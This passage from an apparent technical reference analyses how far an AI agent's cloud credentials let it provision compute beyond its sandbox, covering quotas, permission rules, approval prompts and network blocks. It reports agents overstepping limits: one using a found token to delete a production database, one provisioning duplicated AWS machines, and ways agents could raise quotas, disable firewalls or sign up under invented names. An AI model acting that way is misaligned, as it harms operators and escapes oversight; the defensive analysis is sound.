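With this policy in place, AWS refuses the agent's original request for an m5.2xlarge and any request for a t3.micro in Northern Virginia. (The policy only denies requests, so the agent still needs another one that allows it to start machines.) But the policy doesn't block a thousand requests for one t3.micro each in Frankfurt, or 50 requests for 20 each. Either way, the 1,000 machines would have 2,000 vCPUs in total, a thousand times as many as the agent's container.

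AWS's *Can I do that with policy?* explains that a policy can refer only to the details that the service receiving a request puts in the request's context. For requests to start machines, the article's examples of these details include the machine's type, tags and place in the company's network, but not the number of machines already running.

The context also leaves out some sizes. An administrator can't write a policy that forbids Lambda functions with more than 512 MB of memory, because Lambda doesn't put the memory setting in the context. For requirements that policies can't express, AWS suggests tools that detect an unwanted configuration afterwards and alert someone or reverse it.

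Rules can at least treat principals differently. In one of AWS's examples, users with a "Development" tag may start only small T3 machines, while users with a "Production" tag may start larger ones. A company could tag its agent's role the same way without restricting its engineers. It could also set the rule for a whole account with a service control policy, which AWS's *SCP syntax* describes as a filter on the maximum permissions in the account. Even the account's administrators can't exceed that maximum. Both kinds of rule still apply to one request at a time.

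Schmidt, the consultant who advised putting guardrails before autonomy, recommends blocking expensive machine types. "An agent that can only launch small instances caps its own damage," he argues in the InfoQ article. This rule works when an agent picks too large a machine by mistake. It would have stopped all five of the 48-vCPU machines chosen by the agent behind the $6,531 charge. But it doesn't limit the number of machines. An agent stuck in a loop could request 120 t3.micro machines one after another, and together they would have the same 240 vCPUs, though weaker ones. The agent behind the charge did repeat itself, applying its template several times and duplicating the machines. A quota of 256 vCPUs would have let its first five machines start and refused the next five.

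### Limits that count for one principal

The closest AWS comes to a condition that counts resources is in its Auto Scaling service. *Amazon EC2 Auto Scaling identity-based policy examples* includes a policy that lets users create or update groups only if the maximum size they specify is no more than 10. This policy stops an agent from setting up one group of 32 machines but not 100 groups of 10, because AWS checks the size in each request and doesn't add up the machines across groups.

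The company could name a single group in the policy, which would make 10 a real maximum for machines that the agent gets through that group. But AWS requires anyone who launches machines through a group with a template to also have the general permission to start machines. The agent may be able to use that permission to start machines directly, and the size condition doesn't apply to those.

A few Google Cloud limits do count separately for each principal. In BigQuery, Google Cloud's service for querying large datasets, an administrator can cap how much data each user or service account processes in a day. Google Cloud's *Create custom query quotas* gives the example of a project with ten users and daily limits of 50 TB for the project and 10 TB for each user. A service account that reaches 10 TB has to wait until midnight Pacific Time, but the other users can continue as long as some of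 the project's 50 TB remains. BigQuery applies the limit before it runs a query, so a user with a 10 TB quota can't run an 11 TB query.

A per-user daily quota would suit an agent with its own service account, but the company can't set one for the agent alone. Google Cloud noted in 2025 that customers can't assign a custom quota to an individual user or service account. To limit the agent to 1 TB a day, the company would have to set the same limit for every engineer in the project. Usage is also unlimited until someone sets the per-user quota, and the quota covers only queries billed on demand. Google Cloud also points out that a user who reaches the limit can run the query from another project that has access to the data.

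Google Cloud also caps the number of projects that one user or service account can create, according to its overview of quotas. That cap is useful because every new project comes with its own quotas.

Some Google services limit how many requests each user can send per minute. Such a limit slows an agent down but does not cap the total it can create. An agent that can create 10 machines a minute can have 600 after an hour unless something else stops it.

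These exceptions cover queries, projects and request rates. To cap how many vCPUs an agent has running, the company has to use quotas that count the total across an account or a similar unit.

### What quotas count over

The table compares the ordinary limits on computing capacity. None of the four platforms attaches permissions and these quotas to the same unit.

| Platform | Permissions attach to | Quotas count over | Can a customer set one for a single principal? |
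|---|---|---|---|
| AWS | Users, groups and roles | One account in one region, with separate quotas for groups of machine families | No |
| Google Cloud | Users, groups and service accounts | One project in one region, with separate quotas for most machine families; some projects also have a total for all regions | No (BigQuery has a daily limit per user, with one figure for everybody) |
| Azure | Users, groups and application identities | One subscription in one region, both in total and for each machine family | No |
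| Kubernetes | Users, groups and service accounts | One namespace | No |

How much an agent can provision depends partly on whether a regional total applies on top of the quotas for each machine family. In the sample output in Microsoft's *Check vCPU quotas*, each family has a quota of 100 vCPUs, and the whole region also has a quota of 100. An agent that starts 100 vCPUs of one family therefore can't start any of another. AWS's list of quotas for ordinary machines has no regional total. If a company has a quota of 256 vCPUs for standard machines and 64 for one group of machines with graphics processors, an agent with permission to start both can start 320 vCPUs.

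Google Cloud sets separate quotas for most of its machine families, but it also limits the total number of vCPUs that some new accounts and projects can use across all regions. A project with 48 vCPUs left in one region and 32 left in the overall limit can start only 32 more.

The platforms also differ on whether stopped machines count toward a quota. AWS does not count them, so an agent can create more machines than its quota would let it run at once. Azure counts a machine even after the customer has shut it down and released the hardware, so the agent would have to delete it to free up quota. Google Cloud's vCPU quota covers running machines and reservations, but a second quota limits how many machines may exist in a region, running or not.

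In Kubernetes, the administrator chooses which resources a quota counts, and a poor choice can leave total use almost unlimited. The UK Ministry of Justice's *Namespace/Container Resource Limits* describes a cluster shared by many of the ministry's services, where the standard quota limits the number of pods in a namespace but not their CPU or memory. Staff preferred this because services reserved much more than they needed. One namespace had reserved 2.2 CPUs and was using less than 0.4. The ministry found that this worked well for its own services, but an agent could exploit it by requesting bigger pods. If the cluster has room, a limit of 50 pods allows 50 with 16 CPUs each, or 800 CPUs in total, as readily as 50 with a quarter of a CPU each, or 12.5 in total.

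### How the scopes fit together

The simplest case is a credential and a quota with the same scope. Suppose the agent's credential works in only one AWS account and only in the Frankfurt region, where the account's quota for standard machines is 64 vCPUs. The agent can then run eight m5.2xlarge machines. A ninth fails whether the agent requests it directly, adds it to a CloudFormation stack or gets an Auto Scaling group to launch it, because the quota covers all running machines, whichever identity launched them. A permission rule on the agent's role does not limit what another role launches.

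This is scope alignment for standard machines, provided that no engineers share the account. The company also has to consider Spot Instances, spare capacity that AWS sells at a discount, because the quota doesn't cover them. AWS's *Spot Instance Limits* describes separate limits for them, also for each account and region.

A credential's scope can also be narrower than the quota's. On Azure, customers can divide a subscription into resource groups and give an identity access to only one of them, but the quota still applies to the whole subscription. Microsoft's *Quota operations guide* gives 350 vCPUs per region as the default for large customers with an Enterprise Agreement. If three agents each have a resource group in such a subscription, they share the 350 vCPUs in each region. None of them has a cap of its own, so any one agent can use all 350 and leave none for the other two.

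Amazon's training team had this problem with a hosted sandbox service before it built the system that Yan and colleagues describe. By default, the service limited each account to 1,000 concurrent sessions and to 30 calls per second each for starting, stopping and using them. The team had the limits on starting and using sessions raised. When Python and mathematics training jobs later began replacing their sessions at the same time, calls to stop sessions reached about 117 per second, and agents' attempts at their tasks timed out. So agents that share a quota can interfere with one another even when releasing resources.

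When a credential's scope is wider than a quota's, the agent can use several quotas at once. If the company's credential works in ten regions and each has a quota of 256 vCPUs, the agent can provision 2,560 vCPUs, enough for 320 m5.2xlarge machines, without exceeding any quota. If each region also has a Spot quota of 128 vCPUs, the total rises to 3,840. An agent that can create new projects or accounts can provision even more, since each one comes with its own quotas.

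Permission rules can make quotas a much tighter limit. The sample policy can't cap the number of machines, but it denies every region except Frankfurt, which leaves the agent with the quotas of one region instead of ten. It also allows only the t3.micro, so the agent can't use the quotas for other groups of machine families. If the company denies Spot machines too, the policy and quotas together limit an agent that requests a thousand t3.micro machines to 128, which fill the standard quota of 256 vCPUs.

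Sometimes the scopes of an agent's permissions and of the quotas only partly overlap. Suppose an agent may create machines in one resource group of Azure subscription A and anywhere in subscription B. Each subscription has a quota of 350 vCPUs in the region. Other teams are using 200 in subscription A, so the agent can get 150 there and 350 in B, for a total of 500. If the other teams delete their machines, the agent's maximum rises to 700, even though its permissions and the quotas haven't changed.

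The company might try to limit the agent to 50 vCPUs in subscription A by lowering the vCPU quota there to 250. This works only while the other teams keep using exactly 200. Once the agent is using its 50, those teams can't start another machine, and whenever they delete one, the agent can use the freed vCPUs. The lower quota doesn't limit what the agent can provision in subscription B.

### Why quotas follow accounts

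Cloud providers designed quotas around customers. AWS sets them for each account "to guarantee the availability of AWS resources". Many customers share the same data centres, so a provider needs to know how much each could request in order to plan for sudden demand. For this planning, it doesn't matter which of a customer's engineers or programs sends the request. Google Cloud and Microsoft both warn that a launch can fail for lack of hardware even when the customer has quota left, because a quota doesn't reserve capacity.

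Quotas also limit how much a provider can lose to fraud. Microsoft lists "deceptive or inappropriate consumption" among the risks that quotas reduce, and compares quotas to a credit card limit. Its defaults fit that comparison, since customers with an Enterprise Agreement start with 350 vCPUs and pay-as-you-go customers start with 20 per region. Google Cloud may give trial accounts lower quotas, and raises most of them when the customer turns on billing. When a customer requests a higher quota, Google Cloud considers how long the customer has been with it and may ask for payment in advance. These criteria all concern the account owner, who gets the bill.

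Quotas are also meant to protect customers from their own mistakes. Google Cloud mentions "runaway workloads", which would include an agent that keeps starting machines. But a quota set for a whole company, or for a busy account within it, is usually too large to stop such an agent early. Companies have good reason to keep quotas large, since raising one costs nothing and a low one can prevent an application from adding machines when it needs them.

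### When an agent can raise its own quota

A quota is a poor limit if the agent can get it raised. When a launch fails because the quota is full, AWS tells users to reduce usage or request an increase, so an agent following those instructions could request one. If its credential allows this, it can send the request from the command line. Azure and Google Cloud also accept quota requests through their APIs.

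The provider still has to approve the increase. AWS reviews every request for its virtual machine quotas, while Google Cloud automates most decisions and keeps the criteria secret. Neither review is designed to check whether the customer wanted its agent to have more machines. The request comes from an authorised principal in an account with paid-up bills, so the provider has little reason to suspect a mistake.

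A quota may increase without a request from the agent. In November 2025 AWS (2025) announced that its quota service could adjust quotas automatically according to usage. A customer has to turn this on, which takes a single command in an example from KINTO Technologies (2025). AWS then requests an increase whenever usage of an eligible quota passes 80%, according to AWS's *Service Quotas Automatic Management*. With a quota of 256 vCPUs, the agent would pass 80% with its 26th m5.2xlarge. However, according to AWS's *Service Quotas Automatic Management frequently asked questions*, monitoring can take up to 24 hours to begin, only some quotas qualify, and AWS may turn down the request.

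Google Cloud's version, the quota adjuster, typically tries to raise a quota by 10–20% when peak usage comes close to it. It covers most vCPU quotas for virtual machines. If a project starts with a quota of 256 vCPUs and Google Cloud approves five increases in a row, the quota reaches about 412 at 10% a time, or 637 at 20%. An agent that keeps creating machines generates the usage that triggers each request for an increase, so the quota slows the agent down but doesn't set a fixed maximum.

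For the quota to limit the agent on AWS, the company has to deny the agent the operations that request quota increases and those that start or change automatic quota management. It should also deny opening support cases, since AWS staff can raise quotas too. If these denials are only in the agent's own policy, the agent might start a machine whose role can request an increase. A service control policy prevents this by applying the denials to the other roles in the account. The company would need to exempt one administrator's role so that someone can still raise the quota, and prevent the agent from assuming that role.

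On Google Cloud, the permissions to withhold are `serviceusage.quotas.update`, which allows changes to quotas, and `cloudquotas.quotas.update`, which a user needs to turn on the adjuster. According to Google Cloud, the basic Owner and Editor roles include the first. An agent that runs as a default service account with the Editor role may therefore be able to request changes to its own quota, even if nobody intended this. The company can also set a cap manually, and the adjuster then does not change that quota. Google Cloud's *Implement common use cases* says customers can request lower quotas for a project, a folder of projects or a whole organisation.

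Azure has a role called Quota Request Operator for people and programs that manage quotas. The agent should have neither that role nor a broader one that includes its powers. Microsoft's *Azure Quota Groups* describes groups that let large customers move unused quota between subscriptions without asking Microsoft. A company could use one to move 300 of subscription B's 350 vCPUs elsewhere, leaving the agent 50 there. But an agent with the right role could move the 300 back without prior outside review.

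Kubernetes has no outside reviewer for quota increases either. A quota there is a record in the cluster, and anyone with permission to edit it can raise it immediately. The administrator has to keep the agent from changing or deleting the quota, and from creating namespaces, because a new namespace has no quota until someone adds one.

Even if the company denies the agent all of these operations, its quota on AWS can still rise. AWS automatically raises quotas for ordinary virtual machines as a customer's usage grows, and these increases don't depend on any permission the company could take away from the agent. A company that relies on a quota of 256 vCPUs should therefore check the current value regularly, and it can set an alarm for when usage nears the quota.

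## Where an agent's effective resource boundary lies

An agent's effective resource boundary is the most of each resource that it can cause to exist at once, by any route open to it. A company can work out this boundary if it knows its quotas and which scopes the agent's credentials reach.

The boundary has a separate limit for each resource, such as vCPUs, memory, GPUs and disk space, and an agent may not be able to reach all of these limits at once. According to Yan and colleagues, one type of machine in Amazon's training cluster has enough vCPUs for 46 sandboxes with 2 vCPUs and 8 GiB of memory each, but enough memory for only 21. A program that can start only sandboxes of that size can therefore use at most 42 of the machine's 96 vCPUs.

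"By any route" includes machines the agent gets through a stack, an Auto Scaling group or another role. "At once" means that the boundary doesn't depend on how long the machines run. An agent that can run ten machines has the same boundary whether it runs them for a minute or a month, although the bills would be very different. The container's own 2 vCPUs don't count toward the figure, because the company created the container.

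A stopped machine uses no processors, but its disk still takes up storage. Google Cloud automatically sets its quota for the number of machines in a region, running or stopped, at ten times the regular vCPU quota. If the vCPU quota is 64, an agent can run ordinary machines with at most 64 vCPUs in total, but it could have up to 640 machines in the region, most of them stopped.

### Combining the limits

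The rule below for combining limits is this reference's own formalisation, not a provider's. It arranges the scopes as a tree, with everything the agent's credentials reach at the top, the accounts below that, and each account's regions below the account. If a region has separate quotas for different machine families, each of those quotas gets its own branch. For any scope *s*, and for one resource at a time:

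```
B(s) = min( C(s) − U(s),  B(s1) + B(s2) + ... + B(sk) )
```

B(s) is the most the agent can have in scope s. C(s) is the scope's cap, U(s) is how much of that cap everyone else is using, and s1 to sk are the scopes directly inside s. So the agent's bound is the smaller of the part of the scope's cap that others aren't using and the sum of the agent's bounds in the scopes directly inside s.

If a scope has no cap of its own, its bound is the sum of the bounds of the scopes directly below it. The bound of a scope at the bottom of the tree is the part of its cap that others haven't used, or zero if the agent's credentials don't reach it. If there is no quota at the bottom either, the only limit is the provider's spare hardware.

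The rule is to add up separate scopes because their quotas are independent. Google Cloud says that using a resource in one project doesn't affect the quota available in another. All applications in a project share its quotas. An agent with access to two projects can therefore use both quotas, minus whatever others are using in each.

Azure sets vCPU quotas both for each machine family and for the region as a whole, so the rule also needs to use whichever leaves less. In Microsoft's sample output, 13 families have a quota of 100 vCPUs each, the region has a total quota of 100, and 29 vCPUs are in use. If other people are using all 29, the agent can get only 71, even though the families have 1,271 left between them. Spot machines could add to this, since Microsoft sets a separate quota for them.

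The result is the true maximum as long as every cap covers a whole branch of the tree. The agent can't exceed either figure in the rule, and it can reach the smaller one by filling the inner scopes one after another. Some caps might cut across branches, for example if a company builds its own cap on one machine family across all Azure regions, while Azure caps all the families together in each region. The company can then calculate the maximum with the tree drawn each way and use the lower result. The agent can't exceed that figure but may not be able to reach it.

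The total would be too low if it used a quota's current value when the agent can get the quota raised, or if it assumed that a vCPU quota covers every vCPU. On Google Cloud, customers need only a GPU quota to create certain machines, including the A3 and A4 types, but the vCPUs in those machines should still be included in the total.

### The example company's total

Suppose the agent's role can start standard machines in three regions of the company's AWS account. Each region has a quota of 64 vCPUs, nobody else is using any of it, and the company has blocked Spot machines and every other AWS service that supplies computing. The agent can then provision 3 × 64 = 192 vCPUs, 96 times the 2 vCPUs of its container.

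The agent can also take on a role in a second account, which lets it use one region with a quota of 32 vCPUs. Since it can keep using the first role, the total rises to 224 vCPUs.

If the company then caps the first account at 100 vCPUs, the agent can get only 100 there instead of 192. The company would have to build this cap itself, perhaps with a program that approves each launch and keeps a running total. The cap doesn't cover the second account, so the agent can still get 32 vCPUs there, for a total of 132. A cap of 100 across both accounts would limit the total to 100.

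| What the agent can use | Calculation | vCPUs | Compared with the container |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three regions of the first account | 64 + 64 + 64 | 192 | 96 times |
| The same, plus the second account | 192 + 32 | 224 | 112 times |
| The same, with a cap of 100 on the first account | min(100, 192) + 32 | 132 | 66 times |

Restricting the agent to small machines changes none of these totals. AWS counts vCPUs "regardless of the instance type", so the agent can fill a quota of 64 with eight m5.2xlarge machines or 32 of the small t3.micro. A company that allowed only the t3.micro would still let the agent run 96 machines in the first case, 112 in the second and 66 in the third. (Allowing only the m5.2xlarge would leave 4 of the 100 vCPUs unused in the capped account, because its size doesn't divide evenly into 100.)

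The restriction does reduce memory, from 768 GiB for an agent that fills the three regions with m5.2xlarge machines to 96 GiB for one limited to the t3.micro. On Google Cloud, a rule about machine types could also reduce vCPUs, because most machine families there have their own quotas and barring a family removes its quota from the total.

Other people's machines also reduce what the agent can get. If engineers are using 40 vCPUs in one region of the first account, the agent can get 24 there and 64 in each of the other two regions, or 152 in all. With the cap, it can get only 60, because the engineers' machines count toward the 100. Adding the second account gives 184 without the cap and 92 with it. These figures change whenever an engineer starts or stops a machine, so for planning the company should assume that nobody else is using anything, which gives 224 without the cap and 132 with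 it.

People who steal credentials already work out how much those credentials let them provision. AWS's *GuardDuty Extended Threat Detection uncovers cryptomining campaign on Amazon EC2* describes intruders who used stolen credentials to mine cryptocurrency from November 2025. They first looked up the victims' quotas to find out how many machines they could launch. They then set up Auto Scaling groups for both Spot and ordinary machines to use both quotas. When they could get no more machines through the groups, they requested machines directly to use up the remaining quota.

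### A thousand sandboxes from one credential

An agent doesn't need access to virtual machines to get far more computing power than its container has. It can, for example, open sessions in a hosted sandbox service such as Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Code Interpreter, which Amazon's training team used at first. Yan and colleagues report that an account could have 1,000 sessions open by default at the time, each with 2 vCPUs, 8 GB of memory and 10 GB of disk space.

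A credential that can start sessions in such an account could therefore reach:

- 1,000 × 2 = 2,000 vCPUs
- 1,000 × 8 GB = 8,000 GB of memory
- 1,000 × 10 GB = 10,000 GB of disk space

Each sandbox has as many vCPUs as the example agent's container, and the agent could run 1,000 sandboxes at once. At the default rate of 30 new sessions per second, it could start them all in about 34 seconds. According to AWS's *Session management*, a session in the preview version of the service ended after 15 minutes unless the user chose a longer limit, up to 8 hours. An agent might have to replace expired sessions to keep 1,000 open, but the maximum at any one time would be the same.

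AWS's *Resource and session management* lists `bedrock-agentcore:StartCodeInterpreterSession` among the permissions for using Code Interpreter. A company might well grant it so that an agent can run a little Python, without thinking of it as permission to provision computers.

AWS's *Quotas for Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* lists a default limit of 1,000 sessions with 2 vCPUs each. Quotas apply separately in each region unless otherwise noted, so an agent that can use the service in three regions could have 3,000 sessions and 6,000 vCPUs in total.

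Related tools have their own quotas. In Northern Virginia, an account can by default run 5,000 sessions of the service that hosts agents, each with up to 2 vCPUs and 8 GB of memory, and 1,000 browser sessions, each with 1 vCPU and 4 GB. A credential that can start all three kinds of session could reach 2,000 + 10,000 + 1,000 = 13,000 vCPUs and 52,000 GB of memory. A company that keeps its virtual machine quota low to restrain an agent could leave nearly all of what the agent can provision unrestricted.

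The agent-hosting service can also run on ordinary virtual machines in the customer's account. Those machines count toward the customer's virtual machine quotas, so the company shouldn't add them to the total a second time.

The number of sandboxes would be a much less useful measure of total computing capacity if they differed in size. At its peak, Amazon's own system had 11,858 sandboxes with only 0.1 vCPU each, or about 1,186 vCPUs in total. A thousand sessions of the hosted service would have had more vCPUs than that.

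### Does the sandbox ever set the boundary?

The case against treating a sandbox's limits as the boundary rests on three premises:

1. A container's limits don't count resources on other machines.
2. The agent's credential permits it to create such resources.
3. No other limit counts this agent's total.

If all three are true, the sandbox does not cap the agent's resource use. Each can be disputed, and in some systems at least one is false.

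#### What the container's limits count

A container's processor limit indirectly restricts remote resources, because the agent needs processor time to request them, but it needs very little. Suppose each command takes one second of processor time. If the company cut the container to a hundredth of a core, each command would take about 100 seconds. The agent could still request eight m5.2xlarge machines with each command and fill all three regions in about five minutes.

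The objection is right when new resources stay inside the limit that already covers the agent. They do in Docker's agent sandboxes, as long as the agent has no tool that can start work on the host.

#### Blocking the network

A credential is useless to an agent whose requests can't reach the provider. In the setup that Yan and colleagues use for software-engineering tasks, network rules block all outgoing traffic from a sandbox except replies to incoming requests and traffic within the sandbox itself. The rules also block the metadata service, the sandboxes contain no service-account token, and the agent's tools act only inside them. The usual sandbox limits of 2 vCPUs and 8 GiB therefore do cap the resources available to the agent in this setup.

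The block has to work, and the agent must be unable to remove it. When the team checked six sandboxes labelled as having no outgoing access, all six could reach the internet because the software version that created them had not installed the blocking rules. The software now applies the label only when it installs the rules. Nagashima warns that an agent with administrator rights inside a virtual machine can switch off that machine's firewall, so a restriction that has to survive a full takeover must be enforced from outside the machine.

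Blocking a sandbox's outgoing network access has drawbacks. Yan and colleagues ran 500 correct solutions to programming tasks under different conditions, and 11 got a different verdict when the sandbox had no outgoing access. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxing "safe but high-maintenance" because someone has to configure each new capability. An agent whose job is to deploy software on AWS needs access to AWS's API. If the company blocks everything except that API, the agent can still provision 224 vCPUs.

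#### Asking a person

A company could require a person to approve each request. If that reviewer refuses every request to create resources, the argument no longer holds. A reviewer who tracks the total and refuses to go beyond 20 vCPUs has the same effect as a cap of 20, which is still ten times the size of the container.

Reviewers often approve an agent's commands without looking closely. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of those prompts are probably harmless, so the company also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, it replaced the command in one prompt with a clearly dangerous one. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

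Anthropic published these results to support replacing most prompts with an automated check, and the testers might have been more careful on their own projects. But a request for one more small machine should be harder to catch than a clearly dangerous command, because it looks just like the requests before it. An agent that fills three regions with t3.micro machines one at a time would make 96 such requests, each needing approval.

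The automated check has been the default for new sessions on several plans since August 2026. It targets actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. Starting another small machine in the company's own account may not fall into any of these categories.

#### Account quotas

AWS enforces quotas on the account in addition to the container's limits. If the agent has its own account, these quotas cap its total use of the resources they cover. If it shares the account with engineers, the quotas still cap what it can provision, but they count its machines together with the engineers' machines.

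Even a quota that counts only the agent's machines may let the agent provision far more than its sandbox allows. A quota of 64 vCPUs is a real limit, but it is 32 times the container's size. The agent's total comes down to the sandbox's limit only if the quota leaves almost nothing to provision. This happens with GPU machines in a new AWS account, where their default quota is zero. The argument that an agent's credentials let it exceed its sandbox's limits can therefore fail for GPUs and hold for ordinary vCPUs in the same account.

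A spend cap might also stop the agent, but how much it could provision before then depends on prices and how quickly the cap takes effect.

#### Running out of hardware

An agent can't use more hardware than exists, and on a company's own servers this limit may be close. *Arctic-SWE* (2026) describes a server running 252 sandboxes, each with a limit of 4 vCPUs. The limits add up to 1,008 vCPUs, but the server has only 176 to allocate. By the rule, an agent that could create sandboxes there and had the server to itself could use all 176. In a ten-minute test, the sandboxes' total use peaked at about 50 cores.

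A server with 176 vCPUs would allow the agent 44 times the limit of one sandbox. Physical capacity would therefore keep the agent near its sandbox limit only if the agent couldn't leave the server and other programs had already taken nearly all of that capacity.

In a public cloud, hardware is a less dependable limit. Brucato and Clark (2026), in *AI-assisted cloud intrusion achieves admin access in 8 minutes*, describe an intruder who tried five times to start a p5.48xlarge, a large machine for training AI models, but failed each time because AWS had none available. The intruder then requested a less powerful type, the p4d.24xlarge, and got it. Microsoft suggests that customers facing a shortage try another machine size, zone or region, and an agent that reads the error message could do the same. The customer also doesn't control the spare capacity, which may change from day to day.

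### Hard cases for the definition

#### Resources that cost nothing

A free machine counts toward the boundary just as a paid one does, because the definition concerns resources, not money. Zhu and Wang give the example of an agent that is allowed one active worker, which is a free hosted resource. The agent signs up under four names and gets four workers. The extra workers would not show up in a budget, because their total price is zero.

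Each name is a scope with a cap of one, but there is no cap on all the names together, so the total can grow with every new name the agent invents. Zhu and Wang propose capping the total across everything under the same controlling owner, so that a new grant can't reset the limit.

An agent's resource boundary also includes the quota of accounts and projects that it could create for itself. Google Cloud caps new projects, so the number an agent can add there is finite. If an agent could create five more projects, each with 192 vCPUs of quota, its boundary would rise by 960 vCPUs.

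#### A credential the agent finds

A company may list only the credentials it deliberately gave its agent, but the agent might find others. In April 2026, a coding agent working for PocketOS, a car rental software company, had a problem with its credentials in a test environment. According to AI Incident Database's *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026), the agent searched the code, found an API token in a file unrelated to its task, and used it to delete the company's production database and its backups.

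Abdelwahab explains on the blog of Railway, the cloud provider involved, that the token had access to the whole account, the broadest access a token can have. Railway offers narrower tokens, but its process for creating them didn't make it obvious which to choose.

The PocketOS agent deleted data, but an agent could also use a credential it finds to create machines, so such a credential counts toward the boundary like any other the agent holds. If the agent can read a settings file that contains a key to the example company's second account, the boundary is 224 vCPUs, even if the company never let the agent take on the role there. This is true even before the agent finds the key, because it can search the files. To calculate the boundary, the company therefore has to search everything the agent can read for credentials.

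#### Two agents with one role

Suppose two agents share the role that can use three regions. Either could provision 192 vCPUs if the other used none, so each has a boundary of 192. Together they can also provision only 192, because they share the same quotas. If one is using 100, only 92 are left for the other. Adding the two boundaries would give 384, twice what the pair can get.

Each of Amazon's training jobs limited how fast it created sandboxes, but no limit covered the jobs together. Yan and colleagues caution that such per-job limits "do not bound concurrent jobs' combined bursts". An evaluation with no rate limit once disrupted sandbox creation for their own work and for other jobs.

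Agents may also be able to give each other work. If only one agent can use the second account, but the other can persuade it to start machines there, those 32 vCPUs count toward both agents' boundaries. If a group of agents can instruct each other freely, the company may as well calculate one boundary for the whole group.

#### A person who approves everything

An agent that needs a person's approval for every request can still get resources by asking for them. If the person always agrees, the agent can get 192 vCPUs across the three regions, the same as it could without the approval requirement. Waiting for approval may slow the agent down, but its boundary doesn't depend on speed.

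Most reviewers approve some requests and refuse others, and a company can't know in advance what a tired one will do. A cautious calculation should lower the figure only for refusals the company can count on, such as those required by a firm rule against going above 20 vCPUs. To apply that rule, the reviewer needs to see the running total, which a prompt about a single command may leave out.

Asking users to approve a whole plan may help. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans its coding agent presents, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Plans give people more to disagree with, so the higher rate doesn't prove that they would notice an excessive number of machines. But a reviewer can at least see the total in a plan to start 96 machines in three regions, which they couldn't in 96 separate prompts for one machine each.

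## How much an agent can spend before a limit acts

The effective resource boundary leaves out time, so it isn't enough to estimate a bill. A company also needs to know how fast its agent can spend and how long someone would take to notice and stop it. Exposure combines these figures:

```
exposure = spending rate × (time to detect + time to shut down)
           + cost of whatever keeps running
```

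The last term covers machines, disks and other resources that survive the shutdown.

The example agent can provision 224 vCPUs across the company's two accounts. At an assumed 5 cents per vCPU per hour, a round figure for ordinary machines, it can spend $11.20 an hour. If an engineer notices after 23 hours and needs one more to shut everything down, the agent can spend $268.80 in that time. But if the engineer overlooks the 32 vCPUs in the second account, they will keep costing $1.60 an hour, or about $1,170 over the next month.

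### When an agent keeps adding machines

If an agent adds machines gradually, its spending rate rises for as long as nobody stops it. Suppose it starts from nothing and adds machines steadily, so that its spending rate goes up by $20 an hour every hour. After t hours it is spending 20t dollars an hour. Its average rate over the whole period is half that, which gives the total cost in dollars:

```
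cost = ½ × 20t × t = 10t²
```

After 24 hours the machines have cost 10 × 24² = $5,760. After 15 minutes, a quarter of an hour, they have cost 10 × 0.25² = $0.625, or about 63 cents. (If the agent instead adds a whole $20 batch at the start of each hour, the figures are $6,000 and $5.)

Because the cost grows with the square of time, doubling the delay quadruples the bill. Taking an hour to respond to an alert adds $30 if the alert comes after one hour, but $490 if it comes after 24. By the end of the first day, the machines cost $480 an hour. If the engineer then stops the agent but forgets to shut down the machines, the second day costs $11,520, twice as much as the first.

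A quota can stop this growth. If the company's quotas leave room for machines costing $100 an hour, the agent reaches that rate after five hours, having spent $250. It then spends $100 an hour for the remaining 19 hours of the day, for a total of $2,150. An agent that fills the quotas immediately spends $2,400. The company can estimate the worst case for machines by multiplying the hourly price of everything inside the agent's boundary by the delay. The estimate leaves out services that charge per use, such as data transfer and calls to AI models.

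### The DN42 incident

The agent behind the $6,531 card charge repeatedly provisioned the same resources in May 2026, according to *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42* by the network engineer Lan Tian (2026). DN42 is a hobby network whose members practise running the internet's routing and naming systems over private connections.

On 9 May an account called JertLinc3522, which described itself as a friendly AI agent, asked DN42's volunteer administrators to register it. Its user wanted an index of the network. DN42 keeps its registry in a git repository, and the agent said its instructions kept it from writing code in those, so it wanted the volunteers to do that part. It also said it had a deadline the following week, when its AWS key would expire. The volunteers pointed it to the registration guide and told it to ask its owner for permission.

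The owner agreed, according to *An AI Agent Burned $6,531 on AWS to Scan a Hobby Network* (2026), a blog post written with AI assistance that quotes Lan Tian's account at length. The agent then submitted a proposal to scan a huge block of addresses every hour. InfoQ reports that the operator had given the agent full access to AWS. For the scan, the agent chose load balancers, Lambda functions and five m8g.12xlarge machines, each with 48 vCPUs (240 in total) and a 22.5 gigabit-per-second network connection.

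More hardware could not have made the plan work. The block contains about 10³⁶ addresses, and one participant estimated that scanning even a tiny part of it at 100 gigabits per second would take about a thousand years. The agent urged the volunteers to hurry because its machines were "already provisioned and standing by, consuming credits with each passing hour". This backfired, and several participants set out to waste its tokens and AWS resources, partly by giving it calculations and pointless chores.

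After about a day the operator stopped the agent, complaining of high costs and many charges on the card. About an hour later, an email to DN42's mailing list gave the AWS bill as $6,531.30 and asked for donations in cryptocurrency. The operator later reported that AWS had reduced the bill to $1,894. The explanation was that the agent had repeatedly deployed the same CloudFormation template, duplicating the machines, load balancers and functions. Community members estimated that a server costing $5 a month could have done the job, and the original charge would have paid for one for about 109 years.

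Much of this information comes from the operator, as Logan Kelly points out on the blog of Waxell, a company that sells controls for agents. The operator is the source for the original bill, the reduction and the explanation about the template. Outsiders can't easily check the messages, because the request on DN42's code site requires a login and the email is missing from the public archive. Lan Tian also gives the bill as $6,531.10 in one place.

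The later reports don't break down the $6,531.30 bill, which is too large for the cluster's five machines alone. At 5 cents per vCPU-hour, their 240 vCPUs cost $288 a day, so the agent would have needed about 23 copies of the cluster running all day to reach that total through machines alone. One participant mentioned "30 aws servers", which would be six copies. The rest may have come from the load balancers, the functions and outgoing traffic, which the participants also tried to run up.

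### Which limit would have stopped it

The operator's AWS account evidently had a high vCPU quota. Running all five machines in one region required a quota of at least 240 vCPUs there, and each further copy of the set in that region required another 240. AWS would have refused even the first machine if the quota had been below 48. But to stop the agent, the quota would have had to be that low in every region, and the agent's full access would have let it request increases. A vCPU quota also wouldn't have limited the load balancers or outgoing traffic.

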